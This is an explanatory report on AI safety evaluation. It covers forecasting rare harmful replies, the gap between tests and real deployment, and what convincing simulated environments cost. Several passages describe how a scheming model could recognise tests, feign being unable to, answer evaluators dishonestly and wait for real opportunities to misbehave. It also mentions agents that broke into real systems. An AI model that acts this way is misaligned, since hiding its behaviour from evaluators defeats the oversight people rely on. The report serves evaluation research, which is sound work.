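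Some methods search for rare inputs instead of rare replies, and their estimates can be misleading. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the probability that a random input makes a small model produce a particular token. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no inputs that triggered them, so the estimated probability was zero. They then compared two methods that avoid this problem. One had less bias, while the other tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice if missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm.

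### Forecasting the worst question

All these methods try to make failures happen. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) cautions that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. Forecasting instead extrapolates from near misses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with the elicitation probability of a question, which is the chance that the model's reply to it will show some unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probability among a set of questions grows predictably with the size of the set. For each question they calculate a score,

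ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. If S is the share of questions that score above ψ, then for the highest scores ln S is close to a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it, so −ln p for the worst question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase.

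| Number of questions | −ln p for the worst | Elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

A test with one reply to each of the 1,000 questions would probably have shown no failures. But the forecast is that a million questions would include one that gets a harmful answer in about 5% of replies.

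Jones and colleagues tried this with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst question would draw out a harmful reply more than half the time.

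The forecasts did worse on messages from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from WildChat and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example with a small model, a forecast based on 250 messages underestimated this probability for the worst of 2,050 other messages by a factor of about 60.

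The difference probably comes from the questions. A single model wrote all of Jones and colleagues' questions from similar instructions, so a small sample resembled the rest. Real messages include rare kinds that a small sample may miss. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, while ten billion uses will include about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary messages, and no forecasting method can recover the rare kinds missing from the sample.

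Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model to make its worst cases easier to predict. During training, they repeatedly used a small subset of inputs to forecast the highest risk scores in a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error. They allowed only changes that lowered an input's risk, so that the model couldn't become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. However, the large set presumably has to contain the rare kinds of input, so a kind that nobody has collected could still cause an unexpected failure.

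### Why a chatbot has no road

A driving simulator can rely on recordings of how people drive, and the laws of physics limit what other cars can do next. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a probability for every message people might write. Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of questions in their tests and say that modeling ordinary users is an important next step. For conversations with several exchanges, their method would also need a simulated user to write each reply, and simulated users differ from real ones in ways that change the results.

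Small changes in wording also matter more than small changes in a road. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. The most effective rewording raised it to 19%. A tester who had measured the probability for the original question to within 10% would still have known very little about the risk from people who ask the same thing in their own words.

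This also makes forecasts across questions look better than they are. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the prediction was close. But they split the questions at random, so almost every question in the 70% had a reworded version in the 30%. New users also bring new subjects, and people who want a harmful answer adapt their questions to the model, whereas drivers who cut in usually aren't looking for cars that can't cope with it.

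For testing chatbots, recorded conversations are the closest equivalent to real roads. A company could use a cheap classifier to pick out the riskiest one in 1,000, replay only those and weight the results to correct for the selection. This would let it measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, the limit of OpenAI's replays. Collecting 100,000 different risky conversations would mean screening 100 million, which is feasible for a company whose chatbot receives billions of messages a day. An outside evaluator using the million conversations in WildChat would get only about 1,000 risky ones. Replaying each of them 100 times would precisely measure the model's failure rate on those 1,000, but would provide much less information about conversations outside WildChat.

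The architecture firm can supply the missing probability for the agent on the shared drive. Testers can measure in simulation how often the agent deletes the only copy of a contract from a folder marked "old". An ordinary program can then count such folders on the firm's real drive without giving the agent access to it. If the agent makes the mistake once in 200 attempts and the drive has 40 such folders, the chance of losing at least one contract is about 18%, assuming the mistakes are independent. The chance is lower if some of the contracts have backups.

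## When a convincing test costs too much or cannot be made safely

The architecture firm's estimate is right only if the agent treats contracts on the real drive as it treated the simulated ones. A more realistic simulation can make that more likely. But Charlie Griffin, of the University of Oxford and UK AISI, argued with co-authors in 2026 that one difference between testing and real use will remain however realistic everything else becomes.

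### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Testers who don't yet trust a model have to limit the harm it can do during a test. The company that later deploys it has to give it more freedom, because a model that can't affect anything isn't useful. Griffin et al. call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. They are concerned about a scheming model, which hides its aims and behaves well until it has a good chance of achieving them. Such a model would only need to recognise a few real situations in which misbehaving would succeed, even if it couldn't tell every test from every real task.

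In the test, a simulated mail server accepts the agent's emails but never delivers them, while in real use they arrive. Better copies of the firm's software don't remove this difference. A tester could remove it by delivering the emails, but then the test could do real harm, as several did in 2026 when agents reached the live internet.

The difference between a test and real use matters only if the model can perceive it. When an agent deletes a file, it gets the same confirmation whether the file is real or invented, and in a ten-minute task it never learns what happened next. In a task that lasts for weeks, it sees the consequences. If it deletes a contract, someone asks where the contract went, and the tester has to invent that person, the client and perhaps the client's lawyer. The difference probably causes the most trouble in long tasks that give an agent wide powers. Besides making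 the test more realistic, a company can reduce the difference by giving the released agent fewer permissions.

### Measuring awareness before release

The same difference prevents evaluators from directly measuring how well a new model tells tests from real use, because they would have to watch it in both and can't put it to real use until they have decided it is safe. They could compare its behaviour in a pretend test and a pretend deployment. But both would be tests, and a capable model might recognise both, behave well in each and still misbehave after release.

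Indirect measures have a similar problem. An evaluator can count a model's remarks about being tested, or train a probe on its activations, but checking that either measure is accurate requires examples of the model in real use.

EvalDetectBench avoids this by showing models finished transcripts, including real ones. Many of the real transcripts came from other models, and Li and colleagues found that this distorts the result. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the judges thought it was. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with the judge's own model didn't remove the effect. They recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models, which a developer may have from an older release. They also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A scheming model could give wrong answers to appear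 unable to recognise a test.

Another idea is to build a series of tests ranging from obvious to convincing, and to note where the model stops recognising them as tests. This would work with an honest model, but a dishonest one could pretend to stop recognising them earlier than it really does.

Griffin and colleagues expect a reliable measure to be hard to find because it would solve many other problems. Developers could use it to make their tests indistinguishable from real use, then train a model in those tests until it stopped misbehaving.

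### The cost of keeping a fake consistent

Vojta Kovařík and several collaborators think the cost of faking a situation rises faster than the cost of spotting a flaw in the fake. They use "entanglement" to mean how much a model must know about its surroundings to do a task. *Entanglement between an AI and its environment* illustrates this with chess. A robot that plays at a real board sees the whole room, but a program that gives advice needs only the moves, or just the current position. Below some minimum of information, the program can't give good advice.

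That minimum depends on how accurate the work has to be. A model can suggest a decent holiday from a country, a season and a liking for hiking, which a tester can invent in a minute. But one missing invoice makes a tax return wrong, so the tester has to include the invoices for the task to make sense, and any invented ones have to agree with the bank statements.

This agreement may be why faking is so expensive. Ten facts form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 100 facts form 4,950. The tester has to avoid every contradiction, while a model could recognize the test by noticing just one, or a few oddities that are unlikely to occur together.

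For very complex tasks, *The Argument*, a page on the group's website, predicts a different failure. The invented situation may contradict itself so badly that no sensible response exists, as if an accountant had to file a tax return for a company whose accounts couldn't be true. Even a cooperative model might then act arbitrarily, and the tester would learn little.

The number of pairs overstates the tester's work, though, because software can keep many facts consistent automatically. Microsoft's *Echoverse* rebuilds closed systems such as email and banking as synthetic worlds, each with a database that records what every action changed. MyPCBench fills all the programs on a simulated computer from one description of a fictional person. Neither needs anyone to check each pair of facts. The work is more likely to grow steeply where the invented world refers to the real one, because a model's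 training data covers many real companies, people and events, and testers don't control those.

A tester could also invent details only when the model looks for them, and roll the model back whenever the model notices a mistake. Petri's auditor already rolls conversations back for other reasons. Kovařík doubts that this would keep saving work in a complex situation. The tester might have to go back a long way to fix a contradiction, or might see that the model was suspicious but not know why. After enough of these repairs, it could take less work to build that part of the world properly.

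### What a proof would need

The claim about costs is still a conjecture. *Open Problems*, another page on the group's website, describes three obstacles to proving it.

- Nobody has a good definition of minimum entanglement. The group tried measuring how much information the solution to a task shares with the state of its environment. The resulting definitions either counted trivial connections or relied too much on one branch of mathematics to capture the idea.
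- "Indistinguishable" could mean several things. A fake might survive one question but not a long interaction, or fool a model with limited computing but not a stronger one. What researchers can prove depends on which meaning they choose.
- The proof itself is missing. In some mathematical problems, researchers can hide a planted solution in random data so well that nobody can tell it was planted, and in others they can't. The group doesn't know which kind of problem faking a real situation resembles.

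The intuition that a simulated world is easier to detect than to build doesn't show that detecting one is easy. It comes partly from computer science, where confirming an answer is often easier than finding one. A contradiction is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and building a whole world without any looks like the harder task of finding an answer. But a model that suspects a test still has to find a contradiction before it can confirm it.

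The group would most like to prove that the resources needed for a convincing test grow faster than any fixed power of the task's entanglement. It would also welcome a counterexample, meaning a broad class of complicated tasks that testers can fake with few resources.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves something related. The proof concerns a model that behaves dangerously only under some condition that is rare in tests and common in real use. If the condition occurs in a share ε of tests and a share δ of real use, and the evaluator runs m random tests, then in the worst case any estimate of the real risk will on average be wrong by at least

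(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is how much more harm the model does when the condition holds. Suppose the condition occurs in one test in a million and one real use in ten, and the model always does harm when it holds and never otherwise, so L is 1. After 100,000 tests, the average error could still be at least 2.3 percentage points, when the true risk is either 0 or 10%. The evaluator would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of meeting the condition even once.

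The result assumes that tests and real use differ in this way, so it doesn't show that removing the difference would be too expensive for testers. Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator would need if a probe could detect the condition from the model's internals. This might get around the limit, but the evaluator may need samples from real use, which don't exist before release.

### A fake future internet

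The group has designed but not yet built an experiment to test the conjecture. An agent with web access makes a series of requests, which in real use would return live websites. In the test, a program intercepts each request, looks at the real internet and tries to convince the agent that the date is a week later than it is. The program can't just copy the web, because next week's web doesn't exist yet.

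The difficulty would rise in two ways. First, the simulation would cover more, starting with one software project's online repository, then an approved list of websites, then a company's internal systems, and finally the whole internet. Second, it would face closer scrutiny. At the lowest level, an agent busy with an unrelated task might notice something odd. At the next, the researchers would ask it afterwards whether the internet was real. Then an agent would deliberately look for contradictions, and finally the researchers would add checks they had written by hand.

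The researchers would compare four ways to build the simulated environment. The first and simplest serves today's internet unchanged. The second has a language model alter pages so that they seem to come from a week later. The third does the same but returns an error for the sites that are hardest to fake, and the fourth generates everything. If the conjecture is right, company systems and the whole internet will be far harder to fake than a repository or a short list of sites. The researchers plan to start with the repository and the short list of sites, and to leave out the hand-written checks.

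A cheap fake company that survived deliberate probing would be strong evidence against the conjecture. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the date is unusually hard to fake. It affects almost everything online, and most testers don't need to change it. Google's Mirror Dimension, for example, already answers an agent's requests with thousands of simulated sites without having to pretend that time has passed.

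Until somebody runs the experiment, the group suggests using a cruder measure, the ratio of what people spend preparing a model for a real task to what testers spend imitating the task. Researchers could check whether this ratio predicts which tests models recognise.

### Why it matters that fakes are cheap

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* (Kovařík and Gavenčiak, 2026) points out that a model might not need to find a flaw in a simulation to tell tests from real situations. If a situation would cost more to fake than anyone would pay, it is probably real. Evaluators therefore have to consider how many fakes of a situation they can afford, as well as how good each one is.

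Suppose a situation in which a model could do serious harm really occurs 10 times, and evaluators have $1 million to imitate it. If R is the number of real cases, B the budget and c the cost of each fake, then

share that are real = R / (R + B/c)

Suppose evaluators have $1 million to spend on fake cases, and there are 10 real ones. If each fake costs $1,000, they can make 1,000, so 10 of the 1,010 cases are real, or about 1%. If each fake costs $1 million, they can make only one, so 10 of the 11 cases are real, or about 91%.

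This assumes every fake is convincing. If the model recognises some of them, only the rest help hide the real cases. The last column shows what happens if it recognises 99% of the fakes.

| Cost of each fake | Fakes for $1 million | Share real if none are recognised | Share real if 99% are recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 100 | 9% | 91% |
| $100,000 | 10 | 50% | 99% |
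| $1,000,000 | 1 | 91% | 99.9% |

If only ten of a thousand simulated environments fool the model, they are no more useful than ten perfect ones that cost $100,000 each. On a fixed budget, spending ten times as much on each environment is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the model more than ten times as likely to be fooled.

From the same figures, we can work out how likely evaluators are to catch a model that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose the model can't tell tests from real cases and misbehaves with the same small probability in each. If evaluators run 100 tests before every real case, the first misbehaviour is 100 times as likely to happen in a test as in a real case. With one test for all ten real cases, the odds are 10 to 1 against the first misbehaviour happening in the test.

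Evaluators can improve these odds by resetting an expensive fake environment and using it again, since the model doesn't remember earlier runs. If reruns cost almost nothing, a single $1 million environment could supply a thousand cases. But because those cases would all repeat one task, evaluators would learn little from them about how the model behaves in other situations.

Running the tests later would be cheaper too, because the price of computing at a given level of ability falls quickly. Kovařík agrees that evaluators should test old models in situations they couldn't afford to fake earlier. These tests could show what went wrong, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

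### Asking people to tell the difference

The researchers who described the safe-to-dangerous shift have also proposed a way to limit its effect. Evaluators can't safely let an untrusted model explore a real deployment, but they could send in a team of trusted experts. The experts would work in two settings without being told which was which. One would be close to the planned test, and the other would be as dangerous as real use, with working coding tools, a real computing cluster and the live internet. If the experts couldn't tell the two apart, a model of similar skill probably couldn't either.

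Language models are better than people at some parts of this, such as inferring a lot from a small sample of text. The researchers would therefore label records of the experts' sessions as test or real and train a classifier on top of the untrusted model to predict the labels. This uses the model's ability to read the evidence without letting it act, and the researchers think a model of about expert level is unlikely to resist such training successfully. They would need to check the classifier on kinds of test it hadn't seen, because it might have learned to recognize only the kinds it was trained on.

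The experts would have some advantages over the model, such as noticing how long things took and knowing recent news. These make the estimate cautious, because the experts might see through a test that would fool the model. A more serious gap is that a model might infer something that led it to explore differently, and the classifier would have data only from the places where people had chosen to look.

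The method also provides little information about rare situations. If the team worked through 300 real sessions and never confidently identified one as real, the rule of three would still allow about 1% of sessions to be recognisable as real. A scheming model might need only one such session, and at that rate there would be ten million in a billion.

Using a human team would also be expensive, especially with specialists. Evaluators can run two cheaper checks first. They can train a classifier on the opening prompts alone, which is safe but misses anything a model would learn by exploring. They can also use sessions from an older model already in use, though that model may not have tried hard to work out whether it was being tested. Neither check gives an upper bound on how well a model could tell. The researchers expect even the human team to work only for models up to about expert level.

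### Giving the model the same information in tests and in use

Testers can also make a convincing test cheaper to build by limiting what the model sees. This works only if the company imposes the same limits after release. If a model never has web access in tests but always has it in real use, it can recognize a test by the missing access.

This is easy for the agent on the shared drive, because tidying folders doesn't require the web and the firm can withhold it in both cases. The firm could also hide clients' names, show the agent only the folders it has to tidy, and require approval for anything more. Kovařík and Gavenčiak suggest that companies could refuse some requests at random in both settings, so that a refusal doesn't reveal which setting the agent is in. They also suggest lowering the quality of a real camera's pictures to match the best that testers can fake.

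The method doesn't work when the model needs the information for its task. A model can't prepare a tax return without the income figures, or help to run a company without information about the company. Staff with a deadline may also ignore the limits and give the model whatever it asks for, and the real work then no longer matches the test.

Companies could add deliberate mistakes to real use so that mistakes in a test look normal, but this seems less promising. They can imitate only the flaws they know about, and they can't risk putting errors into anything the task depends on.

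Evaluators could instead tell the model that realistic tests are expensive, and ask it not to look at more than it needs, not to investigate whether it is in a test, and to report if it becomes sure either way. They could then treat it as a warning if the model breaks these requests. But some tasks reveal so much that even a well-behaved model would become sure, and a company eager to release a product might ignore the warnings.

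### Using the developer's own work

An AI company that wants to test whether a model would sabotage AI research can use its own code, messages and experiments, whereas an academic has to make up a laboratory. Kovařík and Gavenčiak consider tests built from real work the most promising answer to the cost problem.

The evidence so far supports this for coding. When UK AISI ran real tasks through its test scaffold, models couldn't reliably tell the transcripts from the originals, and OpenAI's simulated tools reached a realism win rate of 49.5%.

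Outside evaluators can also use the approach in their own work. For example, someone who writes grant proposals can test whether a model gives honest advice on a real one. But they can't use it for the most dangerous situations, which mostly arise inside companies, so the company that wants to release the model has to run the cheapest tests of those. An outside evaluator could design a test for the developer to run on private data, but would then depend on the developer's account of the result.

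The tester also has to disconnect real work from its consequences. For a single reply, this may only mean not sending it. For a month of research, the tester has to supply results for experiments that the model chose but nobody ran, so copying real work saves much less. If nobody has yet given a model a certain kind of power, there is no real work involving that power to copy.

### Whether current models behave like this

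All of this matters most for a model that deliberately waits for a safe opportunity to misbehave, and there is little sign that current models do. Gemini misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of simulations when Google tested it in 17 scenarios with a system called Gram. The rate fell to nearly zero as the simulations became more realistic, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). A model waiting for a convincing opportunity should have misbehaved more as realism increased. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 mistakenly treated real targets as simulated.

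These findings are weaker evidence about a very patient model, because it would behave well in every simulation evaluators could afford and so look the same as a harmless one. A more realistic scenario may also contain fewer hints that push a model towards misbehaviour, which alone could explain Google's result. UK AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might miss this.

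Kovařík found that current models already describe much of this reasoning when a user asks how a misaligned model would respond to human oversight. Describing a strategy is very different from following it, and Kovařík and Gavenčiak don't claim that a model is likely to follow it. They set out what testing could establish if one did. Evaluators can look for an early sign by checking whether an agent gathers much more information about its surroundings than its task requires. This check will work best on simple tasks, because a complicated task requires the agent to learn most of that information anyway.
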